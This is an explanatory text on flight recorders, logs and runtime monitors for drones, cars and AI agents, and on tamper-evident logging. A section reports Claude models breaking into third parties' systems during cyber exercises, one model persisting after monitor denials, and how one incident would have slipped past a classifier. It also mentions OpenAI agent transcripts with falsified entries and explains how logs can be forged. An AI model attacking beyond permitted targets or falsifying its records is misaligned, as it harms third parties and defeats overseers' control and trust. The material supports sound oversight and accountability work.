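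A car's event data recorder holds recent data in temporary memory, which it keeps overwriting, and copies it to permanent memory only when triggered, usually by an impact above a certain severity or the release of an airbag. This takes very little storage, and a saved event can last for years. *Event Data Recorder Trigger Probability in the Crash Investigation Sampling System Database* (Watson, Bonugli and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,960 US crash cases. Older events unrelated to the crash under investigation had stayed in memory for an average of 3,595 ignition cycles, which is about two and a half years for a car started four times a day.

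A recorder may fail to save a crash that only just reaches the trigger threshold. One threshold in US rules is a change in speed of 8 km/h during the impact. Watson and colleagues estimated that Toyota recorders had an 87% to 99% probability of having saved an event at exactly that threshold. For other makes built to the federal standard, the estimate was 58% to 93% in collisions between vehicles.

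Some serious accidents change a vehicle's speed by much less than the 8 km/h threshold. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a pedestrian weighing 75 kg at 40 km/h and the two move on together, the impact slows the car by only 1.6 km/h. The car would have to be travelling at 200 km/h for the impact alone to slow it by 8 km/h. A recorder that relied on this trigger could therefore fail to save data from a fatal accident. It would also save nothing when a driverless car swerved and missed a pedestrian by centimetres, or when a drone flew smoothly through a restricted zone.

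Even when the trigger works, the saved period may be too short. US rules originally required car recorders to keep five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. A study for NHTSA found that this missed the moment when the driver began to steer away in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. It also found that 20 seconds would cover drivers' actions before the crash in 90% of cases. The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which is 20 times as much data. Carmakers objected to the timetable, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change, which will now phase in over four years from September 2028. UN rules for driverless cars set their own recording periods.

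Neither design works well for harm that builds up slowly. Winfield and colleagues describe an imaginary accident in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. One cause is that a cleaner has been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, which has almost certainly damaged its sensors. The recorder holds 24 hours of data, enough to show that the sensors are giving wrong readings but not when they began to fail. The investigators learn about the disinfectant by interviewing the cleaner. The paper also lists psychological harms, such as a user coming to believe that the robot cares for them. No single moment in such a case would set off a trigger.

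| Incident | Continuous store that overwrites | Store that saves after a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that cuts the power | Keeps the last hours | Keeps the last seconds |
| Near miss | Keeps it until new data replaces it | Usually saves nothing |
| Harm that someone reports weeks later | Has probably overwritten it | Keeps it if the trigger worked |
| Damage that builds up over months | Keeps only the latest stage | Usually saves nothing |

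Designers can combine the two, with a continuous store of several hours and a trigger that copies the relevant part somewhere safe. People should also be able to set off the trigger, since a passenger or bystander may notice a near miss that the software doesn't detect. To capture slow changes, the recorder could also keep a small summary for much longer. At 100 bytes a second, a record of sensor health and error counts would take almost four months to fill 1 GB.

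Another reason to store some raw data continuously is that designers may not foresee which data an investigation will need. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which the owner later finds broken. The robot logs each time something presses its bumper. Collisions with walls usually come 30 seconds apart as it crosses the room, or five seconds apart as it turns a corner. A collision after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something else, perhaps the vase or a cat that then knocked the vase over. A log of the robot's position every five seconds might have shown what happened, but the designers may not have thought it relevant.

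Kacianka and colleagues conclude that a log of chosen events can contain only the kinds of event its designers expected. They recommend making logs extendable, so that people can add new fields after an incident, and combining them with outside observation, such as a camera in the room. New fields help only with later incidents, but a camera that was already running might have recorded an unexpected cause, such as a cat knocking over a vase.

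### The record of an AI agent

An AI agent has no motors or bumpers. It acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software together with the results that come back, so its recorder has to capture text instead of motion. The aim is still to let authorised people reconstruct what the system did and how it came to do it. The stored sequence of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results is the agent's transcript. A useful log contains the transcript and some information about its circumstances:

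| What to store | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the developer, the company using the agent and the user | What each of them asked for, and which norms the agent received |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and how much randomness its settings allowed |
| Retrieved text, such as web pages and documents | What information the agent had, including false or malicious text |
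| Reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts | What plan the model described, and which alternatives it rejected |
| Tool calls with their parameters and results | What the agent did, and what it could see of the consequences |
| Approvals | Who allowed an action, and what they saw when they allowed it |
| A time and an identifier for every action | The order of events, and which agent and request each one belongs to |

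Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old records from a test server and to touch no other computer. The agent deletes live customer records instead. The tool call shows the command and the address of the live server, so the agent clearly broke its instructions. The retrieved text shows that an internal web page, two years out of date, listed that address as the test server, which points to whoever should have updated the page. If the page had been correct and the reasoning text had mentioned that the server was live, the evidence would point instead to the model and to the people who gave it access.

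When an employee approves an action, the log should store the message they saw, along with their name and the time of the click. The message may have read "Delete old test records?" without showing the server's address. A log without the message would then make the employee look more responsible than they were.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable piece of software that adds such a log to an agent. It writes one entry before each action, another after it, and a third if the action fails. The first entry survives even if the action crashes the system. Yu's stated goal is to store the parameters of each tool call, the request that led to it and the chain of reasoning. Before an action, however, the short code sample records only the time, the session, the function name and the fact that the action is about to start. A developer who copied it unchanged would have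 a record of what the agent did but not of why.

When agents work in groups, one may hand part of a task to another, which hands part of that to a third and then shuts down. Even if each agent keeps a perfect log of its own actions, the logs may not show who made the original request. Whoever runs the coordinating software is usually best placed to give that request an identifier and attach it to every piece of delegated work.

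Text takes up little room. A long task might involve a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At about four bytes each, that is 4 megabytes (MB), so 1 GB would hold 250 such tasks. However, the software typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a task has 200 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, logging only the new text takes about 4 MB, while logging the full input every time takes about 400 MB. The shorter log is just as complete if it also records any text the software removed or summarised along the way. Without that record, an investigator may think an instruction was still in the model's input after it had been dropped.

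Companies seldom run out of space for an agent's logs, but their deletion policies often erase old records, as overwriting does on a robot. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days and people discover the harm on day 40, the relevant transcripts may be gone, just as a two-hour voice recorder loses anything more than two hours old.

### What to store when the software has no reason to give

The reason for a decision is easy to record when a person wrote the rule behind it. If the code makes a robot turn left when there is an obstacle on its right, the programmer can add a line that stores "avoid obstacle right" whenever that rule applies.

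A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions, using settings that come from training rather than from a programmer. No single step corresponds to "because there was an obstacle". A developer can also train a network to produce an explanation, but the explanation is another output and may not match what drove the decision. A language model's reasoning text may not match either, so it is worth keeping as evidence but is not equivalent to the reason field in a rule-based robot.

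Many systems combine neural networks with conventional software. In a surveillance drone, a neural network may label a person as a fighter, and a conventional planner may then apply the rule "follow fighters". The recorder can store the label, the network's confidence and the rule, which fully explain the planner's decision but not why the network chose that label. Designers can also store material that lets investigators study the network's choice later.

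The most useful thing to record is the exact input, such as the camera image or text that the model received. With the input and the same version of the network, an investigator can run the decision again, then change details and see what difference they make. Text takes little storage but video takes a lot, and inputs often contain personal data. Somebody also has to keep the old network. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, but one copy is enough for all the logs from that version. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the company using the agent depends on the developer to keep that copy.

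A random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, takes up only a few bytes. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so storing the seed can help an investigator reproduce the same output. The seed may not be enough on its own, because small differences in how the hardware orders its calculations can change the result. Vehicles with many computers have a similar problem. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes how auditors can sometimes replay a system's behaviour from a saved state and its logs, but notes that autonomous vehicles are not deterministic, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different behaviour. It is safest to store the output as well as the seed, so that investigators know what the system originally did even if the replay fails.

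The most detailed option is to store activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Researchers can sometimes use these to detect what information the network was representing. A language model with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 two-byte numbers, produces about 1.3 MB of activations per token. A task of a million tokens would produce 1.3 TB, over 300,000 times as much as the text. Storing all of them is rarely worthwhile, because anyone with the model and the complete text can recalculate them, apart from small numerical differences. Storing a few selected activations makes more sense when a robot's camera images are too large to keep, or when investigators may not have access to the model afterwards.

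### Whether logging slows the system down

Cooper and Levy argue that every record takes some computing power, which a driverless car may need to avoid a collision. The car's computers and sensors have to agree quickly on what is around it, and spending more time on accuracy slows its reaction. Logging uses the same computers, so heavy logging could make the car perform worse. Cooper and Levy doubt that such a car can guarantee a record of every detail of an incident, although US government guidance asks for "all information relevant to the event".

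In 2004, NHTSA proposed that car recorders keep eight seconds of data before a crash. After public comments, it cut this to five, partly to avoid overloading the recorder's processor, which could have malfunctioned and lost the data. The shorter window left out steering data, as NHTSA found in a later study. Kacianka and colleagues also make efficiency one of their four requirements for a log. The other three are that it contains only things that happened, contains everything it should, and resists later changes.

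A separate recorder with its own processor can compress, label and store the data, so the main computer only has to send it. The one-way design of the ethical black box suits this arrangement. However, the draft standard also allows the recorder to run as software alongside the robot's controller, where it would take processor time from the controller.

A system can also save data in two steps, writing it to temporary memory at once and copying it to permanent storage, which is much slower, when it has time. If a crash cuts the power before the data is copied, the record of the last moments, which matter most, is lost. Car recorders therefore carry a small reserve of electrical energy, enough to finish copying the data after the main battery fails.

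Designers can also decide in advance which data to drop when the computer is busy. A driverless car could skip saving a few camera images during an emergency stop but always store its speed, its braking commands and the objects it had detected. It should record that it skipped them, so that nobody mistakes the gap for tampering or a fault. Cooper and Levy, who don't argue for less logging, want standards that specify how vehicles must log, so that manufacturers don't decide alone how to balance performance against evidence.

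Most AI agents can wait until a log entry is safely stored before they act, though a car in the middle of an emergency stop can't. Yu lists reduced performance as a drawback of the audit trail, and uses a programming method that builds the logging calls into the software in advance. The calls themselves add almost no overhead, but the system still has to write each entry. Storing a few kilobytes of text usually takes a few thousandths of a second, while an agent often spends seconds waiting for the model or another program.

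## Detecting violations during operation and responding safely

People usually read a recorder's data after the mission. A monitor is a separate program that checks the data against the system's norms during the mission, while there may still be time to act. Engineers call this runtime verification.

### Three possible verdicts

Someone writes the norm in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning, and software turns the statement into a monitor. During the mission, the monitor only has data on what has happened so far, so it returns one of three verdicts. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the verdict as "satisfied" if every possible continuation would satisfy the norm, "violated" if every possible continuation would violate it, and "not yet known" otherwise.

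A common choice of formal language is temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from NASA's Swift, an experimental electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. After a take-off command, it must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds:

□((cmd = takeoff) → ♢[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

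The square means "always", the arrow means "if this, then that", and the diamond with its numbers means "at some point in the next 40 seconds".

Suppose the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet after 25 seconds. The verdict is not yet known. If the aircraft is still below 600 feet when the 40 seconds run out, the verdict becomes "violated", and nothing it does later can change that. If the aircraft reaches 600 feet in time, it has complied for this take-off, but the verdict on the whole formula is still not known, because another take-off command could follow.

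A monitor checking the rule "Always stay outside the zone" can detect a violation at any moment, but it can't confirm that the system has followed the rule until the mission ends. When such a monitor raises no alarm, people can conclude only that it has detected no violation so far.

Some norms can never receive a final verdict. For example, a monitor can never confirm that a drone has violated or satisfied the norm "keep reporting its position from time to time", because a silent drone might still report later and a drone that has reported many times might stop. A deadline, such as one report every 60 seconds, makes violations detectable. Schirmer and colleagues consider it an advantage of formal languages that writing a norm formally exposes such gaps, which are easy to miss in ordinary prose.

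The verdict also depends on what the monitor can observe. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor may return "true" or "false" only if its observations are enough to establish that verdict. If GPS positions are too far apart to rule out a brief crossing, the monitor should report that it doesn't have enough data instead of reporting that the drone complied.

### Monitors tested on aircraft

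Temporal logic works with statements that are true or false, so other software first has to turn an altimeter reading into "above 600 feet" or "not above 600 feet". Stream-based languages work directly with the numbers. An input stream is a series of sensor readings, and an output stream is a series of values the monitor calculates from them. A trigger is a condition that raises an alarm. In an example from Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor averages the altitude over each second and raises an alarm if two consecutive averages differ by more than five metres.

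That example uses RTLola, a stream-based language from researchers in Saarbrücken. Schirmer and colleagues also use it for a rule that a drone's altimeter must show a sustained rise within a second of the drone receiving a command to climb. At six lines, the RTLola version is easier to compare with the norm than their handwritten equivalent, which takes 41 lines and has to manage timers and stored values itself.

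A monitor must not disturb the aircraft it checks. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, tested a forerunner of RTLola on a flight computer of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), using simulated flights. The main control components ran 50 times a second with or without the monitor. When the monitor collected 100 sets of readings and processed them in a burst, the rates rose slightly, to between 50.1 and 50.3 times a second.

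A monitor that runs on its own chip does not compete with other software for the flight computer. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* describes such a monitor for superARTIS, a large unmanned DLR helicopter. Each of its three sets of checks needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts. When the researchers replayed data from a past mission, the monitor detected all 12 crossings of the permitted area's boundary. They had scheduled a flight test but not yet flown it.

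*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight test of a later version of the monitor, carried out with the manufacturer Volocopter on a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. During the flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station. The boundary check ran in the ground station, so it would not have helped the stray surveillance drone, which had lost its link.

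R2U2, which monitored the Swift, is one of two other tools with a longer connection to NASA. It can run on a chip already in the aircraft. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), it reads sensor values from the aircraft's internal data connection without writing anything back. A statistical model then uses its verdicts to assess the aircraft's health.

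The other tool, Copilot, generates monitors in the programming language C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes Copilot monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of impending dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the team proved that the C code matched the formal specification, and tested that the monitors used limited time and memory and didn't crash.

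The proof tool also found errors in Copilot itself. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. An error like this could make a monitor return a wrong verdict even when the norm is correct. The proof can't detect mistakes in the norm itself. If someone enters 50 feet instead of 50 metres, the monitor will check the wrong distance.

Monitoring each vehicle separately may also not be enough when several work together. Suppose at least one of two drones must watch a road at all times, and each may leave to recharge. If both leave at once, neither has broken its own rules, but the mission has failed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) tests a monitor that combines reports from a group of surveillance drones to detect such failures. The median time from event to verdict was 3.7 milliseconds, and 42 milliseconds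 on a degraded link. If communications are unreliable, the system withholds the all-clear instead of treating missing reports as compliance.

These tests show that monitors can be small and fast enough for aircraft. They provide much less evidence of how often monitors prevent accidents, because most of the tests ended with a report or an alert. Schirmer and colleagues add that the tools are mostly academic and that no single language covers every kind of norm.

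### When the verdict comes too late

Suppose a norm requires that whenever a drone is within 50 metres of a restricted zone, it be moving away within 3 seconds. The drone flies straight towards the zone at 20 metres per second.

| Time since coming within 50 m | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m outside | Not yet known |
| 1 s | 30 m outside | Not yet known |
| 2 s | 10 m outside | Not yet known |
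| 2.5 s | At the boundary | Not yet known |
| 3 s | 10 m inside | Violated |

The monitor works correctly, but it produces its verdict half a second after the drone enters the zone, because the norm gives the drone time to travel 60 metres when the zone is only 50 metres away.

For a warning to be useful, the drone must still have room to stop. The distance it needs is:

warning distance = position error + speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

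The delay includes any time the norm allows, plus the time needed to detect the problem and start responding. Suppose the position could be wrong by 5 metres, an automatic response takes half a second, and the drone can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Braking from 20 metres per second then takes 40 metres. Waiting for a remote pilot to notice the alert, decide what to do and send a command might add 5 seconds.

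| Response | Delay | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, on a predicted crossing | 0.5 s | 55 m |
| Automatic, after the 3 s allowance | 3.5 s | 115 m |
| Remote pilot, on a predicted crossing | 5.5 s | 155 m |
| Remote pilot, after the 3 s allowance | 8.5 s | 215 m |

So 50 metres is too little in every case. With an automatic response and the 3-second allowance, it would be enough only for a drone flying at 10 metres per second or less. Designers can lengthen the distance, limit the speed near the zone, or have the monitor warn before a violation occurs. Baumeister and colleagues chose early warning for the Volocopter drone. Their monitor calculates the distance to each edge of the permitted area and estimates the time until the drone would cross it.

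A longer warning distance also causes more unnecessary alerts. If a zone is a square 200 metres across, a 155-metre margin on every side makes the warning area about six times as large as the zone. Many of the drones in that area may be flying past the zone rather than towards it, so the monitor should use their direction as well as their distance.

Predicting violations is harder when engineers don't yet know exactly how an aircraft will behave. Test pilots deliberately perform aggressive manoeuvres to find out. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that warns pilots of future violations, so that its alerts have a known statistical reliability. That reliability depends on how closely the simulations resemble the real flights.

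### Responding to a violation

The mildest response is to only log the verdict. This takes milliseconds and creates no new physical hazard, but it lets the violation continue. Logging alone is a sensible way to try out a new monitor. In the superARTIS study, researchers pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected satellite signals made the GPS readings very erratic. When they replayed the data, the monitor reported 113 violations by the GPS module and 36 disagreements between sensors. The alarms correctly identified bad data, but an aircraft that made an emergency landing at each one would have been unusable.

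**Alerting a person** takes seconds at best, and much longer if the operator is busy or has to work out what the alert means. It also requires a working communications link. Frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore a real one, and a vague alert may prompt the wrong action. "Zone boundary in 6 seconds, turn left" is more useful than "norm 14 violated". Alerts leave the final decision to a person, which is valuable when applying the norm requires judgement, but only if the person has time to decide.

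**Restricting the system** means blocking a command or limiting what the system can do, such as capping its speed near a zone. The restriction has to take effect before the command does, which leaves at most 20 milliseconds in a controller that runs 50 times a second. Blocking a command can be dangerous if the command was necessary. For example, a drone might be turning towards the zone to avoid a power line that the monitor has no data about. Some filters that correct commands also "chatter", switching rapidly between intervening and not intervening.

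**Handing over to a simpler controller** lets designers use a complex controller most of the time without proving that it is always safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, called Simplex. It combines a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple and trusted backup, and a monitor that switches between them. The Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its secondary controller follows the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. The backup can also be a single manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which rolls an aircraft and then pulls it up to keep it from hitting the ground.

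The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes states that are currently acceptable from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. At 30 metres outside the zone, the drone in the example is in an acceptable state but no longer a recoverable one, because it needs 40 metres to brake from 20 metres per second. Designers often add a margin for how far the system could move before the next check. At this speed, the margin is 20 metres with one check a second and 40 centimetres with 50 checks a second.

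Calculating which states are recoverable is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a safe switching rule depends on how well designers have described the region of recoverable states. A heavier load or a strong tailwind could shrink this region. If the monitor switches too late, the backup can't prevent the violation, and if it switches too early, the system loses performance unnecessarily. The handover can also fail. On the Volocopter project, a monitor raised an alarm if the remote-control system lost its main controller and didn't switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds.

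Stopping is simple for some machines but not for an aircraft. A drone 100 metres up that descends at 3 metres per second takes 33 seconds to land, and there may be a crowd below. Cutting the motors would bring it down faster but more dangerously. If it were flying forward at 20 metres per second, it would travel about 90 metres as it fell, ignoring air resistance, and might crash inside the zone it was supposed to avoid. Stopping can also be dangerous for a driverless car, for example on a railway crossing.

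Designers therefore have to make sure in advance that a safe stop remains possible. The norms that Schirmer and colleagues suggest include two for this purpose. One requires an emergency landing site within a kilometre at all times, and the other requires enough battery for at least two emergency options. A monitor can check both throughout the flight and warn the operator before the last safe option disappears.

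### When obeying the norm is more dangerous

Suppose a surveillance drone is flying beside a restricted zone when a helicopter approaches. The drone can avoid a collision only by crossing a corner of the zone. A monitor that blocked every turn into the zone could cause the collision. Designers need to decide beforehand which norm takes priority and build that order into the system, because there may be nobody who can decide during the flight.

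The norm for a drone could include an exception: "Stay outside the zone unless entering it is necessary to avoid a collision." If the drone then entered the zone to avoid a helicopter, the monitor would report no violation, and a reviewer who searched only for violations might never learn of the entry. The exception also depends on the drone's assessment of the danger, which could be wrong. If a faulty sensor reported a helicopter that wasn't there, the entry would still appear compliant.

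It seems better to keep the zone norm simple, let the higher-priority norm override it, and record both. The record could look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Norm violated | Stay outside the restricted zone |
| Start and end | 10:15:22 to 10:15:30 |
| Norm that took priority | Keep a safe distance from other aircraft |
| Evidence of danger | Helicopter detected by radar and camera at 10:15:17, with the original sensor data |
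| Alternatives considered | Climb: too slow. Turn away from the zone: path blocked by a mast |
| Source of the priority | Rule set 3, with the name of the person who approved it |
| Return to compliance | Left the zone by the shortest safe route |

The verdict is still "violated". The other entries help a forum decide later whether the violation was justified and whether anyone is to blame. The original sensor data matters because the "alternatives considered" are only the software's output, and an investigator may find from it that the mast was much further away than the software calculated.

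The monitor should keep checking the lower-priority norm during the emergency. Avoiding a helicopter may justify eight seconds in the zone, but not another ten minutes there to film.

### What developers reported doing

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build autonomous systems. The survey ran from April to June 2019, and 34 people answered the questions about monitoring during operation.

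| Most common checks | Share | Most common responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and their ranges | 29% | Notify the operator | 30% |
| Requirements | 21% | Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Whether commands had the intended effect | 16% | Act autonomously | 16% |
| | | Adapt the mission autonomously | 14% |
| | | Treat it as a system failure | 14% |

The paper describes these figures as percentages of respondents, but they may be shares of all the answers given, because respondents could choose several answers and the listed figures add up to almost 100%.

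In the survey, simple range checks were the most common method of detecting violations, and half of the reported responses relied on an operator. Relying on an operator works only if the operator has a link to the system and enough time to act. The sample is also small and old. Only 12% of the autonomous components in it used machine learning, so the survey provides little evidence about current systems that depend on neural networks, or about AI agents.

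### Checking AI agents

Some norms for AI agents are as easy to check as a zone boundary. If a company permits an agent to use only one test server, a simple program can compare the address in every tool call with the permitted address and block any call that doesn't match. Since an agent can usually wait while the monitor checks each proposed action, the monitor can block violations before they have any effect.

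Many other norms are too vague to express as a formula. Whether an action breaks the rule "Don't do anything the user would object to" depends on the task, the user and the likely consequences. Developers therefore use other AI models as monitors, which read part or all of the transcript, or just the proposed action, and judge whether it breaks the rules. Unlike a formula, such a monitor can interpret an unfamiliar situation, but nobody can prove that its judgement is correct.

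A monitor can combine the two. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that turns radio conversations between pilots and controllers into a list of events, adds data about the aircraft, and applies formal rules. The rules gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 artificial test situations. On real traffic, the complete system scored 0.85 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. The gap suggests that working out what people said, and which aircraft they meant, was harder than applying the rules. An agent's monitor could similarly use a model to extract the facts and a formula to check them.

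False alarms accumulate over a long task. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in every 1,000. Over 2,000 harmless actions, it would raise two false alarms on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. If every alarm ended the task, the agent would rarely finish. Developers therefore have to consider the false alarm rate when choosing how the system responds to an alarm.

### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

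In September 2026, Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises.

| Monitor | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors for test environments | Block the action, end the task and alert a person | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers for misuse in cyberattacks | End the session | Would have blocked all three incidents |
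| Classifier in the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding product | Deny the action and let the agent continue | Would have blocked two of the three |

The first result is encouraging but not surprising, since Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour. The result doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a new kind of violation. Previously, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

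The cyberattack classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Anthropic therefore scored the models' actions separately, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the public internet. The classifiers would have stopped the incidents but also the permitted exercise, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

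The auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. Anthropic suggests that the third transcript looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. After three denials in a row, the product asks the user what to do. If denials occurred at random, reaching three in a row would take an average of about 7 actions at a 66% denial rate, 11 at 55% and 3,100 at 7%. Real denials probably cluster, but the difference is large enough to show why the third incident might have continued without the product asking anyone.

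If a single denial had ended the task, even the 7% denial rate would have stopped it after about 14 actions on average. That rule would also interrupt many harmless tasks. In Anthropic's limited reruns, one model generally stopped attacking the real target after a denial, while another often kept trying and was denied again. Monitors that relied on the models' reasoning text missed one of the incidents.

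A monitor also needs clear rules to check the model's actions against. None of the exercises' instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to define the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to give this definition to both the model and the monitor. It also asks them to write limits as instructions that a monitor can check, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may turn out to be false, such as "You do not have internet access".

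In a fourth incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the stop command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's system. Testers should check that the stop command works before a task begins, and have an independent way to end the task if it fails.

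## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and available

A monitor uses data within seconds. An investigator may read the same data years later, after it has passed through the hands of people who could lose money or their jobs because of it. A record that the investigator can rely on has four properties, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

| Property | How the stray drone's record could fail | What helps |
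|---|---|---|
| True when written | Jamming shifts the GPS position, and the recorder stores the wrong one | A second, independent sensor |
| Complete | The recorder restarts in flight and misses the turn | Numbered entries; other people's records of the same events |
| Unaltered | After landing, someone changes "no jamming" to "jamming" | Cryptography |
| Available | The manufacturer has the only copy and can't find it | Several copies in different hands |

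Cryptography mainly protects records against alteration. It can show that a drone's stored position is the one the recorder wrote, but not that the drone was there. It also cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder, or make anyone hand over a file. Untrue and incomplete records are a practical problem. For example, some transcripts of OpenAI's agents from 2026 have falsified or missing entries.

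Simple methods can expose many omissions. If a recorder writes an entry every second even when nothing happens, a ten-second gap is obvious. A company can also compare an AI agent's log with the log of the server that received its commands. If the server's log contains 41 commands and the agent's contains 40, the agent's log is missing one. This check is reliable only if the agent can't edit the server's log.

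### How a hash chain works

Like a checksum, a hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, its fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the stray drone's log has four entries. Real fingerprints are often 64 characters long, so letters stand in for them here.

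| Entry | Content | Computed from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:15:10 On planned route | Entry 1 | A |
| 2 | 10:15:20 No jamming detected | Entry 2 and A | B |
| 3 | 10:15:22 Entered restricted zone | Entry 3 and B | C |
| 4 | 10:15:30 Left restricted zone | Entry 4 and C | D |

Someone who wants the crossing to look like a deliberate detour changes entry 2 to "Jamming detected". A reviewer who recalculates its fingerprint gets X instead of B, which reveals the change. If the forger replaces B with X, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because C was calculated from B. The forger therefore has to replace C and D too, which a computer can do almost instantly. All four entries then agree again, so the chain alone reveals an edit only if the forger fails to recalculate the fingerprints from the edited entry onward.

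Deleting the last entry is even easier. Entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed. A reviewer would think the recording stopped while the drone was inside the zone.

Both forgeries fail if somebody else has a copy of D. The altered log ends in a different fingerprint, and the shortened log ends in C. The latest fingerprint therefore has to be stored somewhere that people with access to the log can't reach. An outsider can easily keep it, because a fingerprint typically takes up 32 bytes and the holder doesn't need to see any flight data.

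### What a forger can still rewrite

A recorder normally deposits fingerprints at intervals. If it does so every 100 entries and an intruder takes control of it just after entry 250, the deposits at 100 and 200 protect only the first 200 entries. The intruder can rewrite entries 201 to 250 and invent the next 50. The deposit at 300 will then match the false version, and the chain will protect those entries as if they were true.

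Depositing fingerprints more often shortens the part of the record that can still be rewritten, but a drone without a radio link can't deposit any in flight. The record of its whole flight can be rewritten until someone deposits the final fingerprint after landing. An inspector could copy that fingerprint before the operators or the manufacturer download anything.

Forward-secure keys give a recorder some protection while it is disconnected. The recorder and an outsider start with the same secret key. The recorder uses the key to compute an authentication code for entry 1, then puts the key through a one-way function to get the key for entry 2, and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 250 finds only the key for entry 251. They can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so they can't produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 250 entries. They can still invent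 new entries, or cut off the end of the log so that recording seems to have stopped early. The outsider must keep the starting key away from the operator, who could otherwise regenerate every later key.

To check one entry in a plain chain against a deposit, a reviewer needs every later entry up to that deposit. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints each entry, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until only one, the root, remains. With 100 entries, a reviewer who has the root can check any one of them with seven other fingerprints, or 224 bytes. A company can then prove that an entry belongs to the log without revealing the other 99.

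### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and outside deposits. The recorder intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the command that ran and its effects, along with any human approval, the sources used, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. It also stores the results of the automatic rules applied to the action.

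The recorder links entries in a hash chain and groups every 100 into an epoch. For each epoch, it builds a Merkle tree, combines the root with the previous epoch's fingerprint, and publishes the resulting 32 bytes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. The full entries stay off the blockchain. The operator can encrypt each entry with a separate key, then decrypt selected entries for an auditor without revealing the rest.

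The design leaves out the agent's reasoning text. The paper argues that this text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These are real obstacles, but leaving the text out can deprive investigators of their only evidence of what the agent had noticed before it acted.

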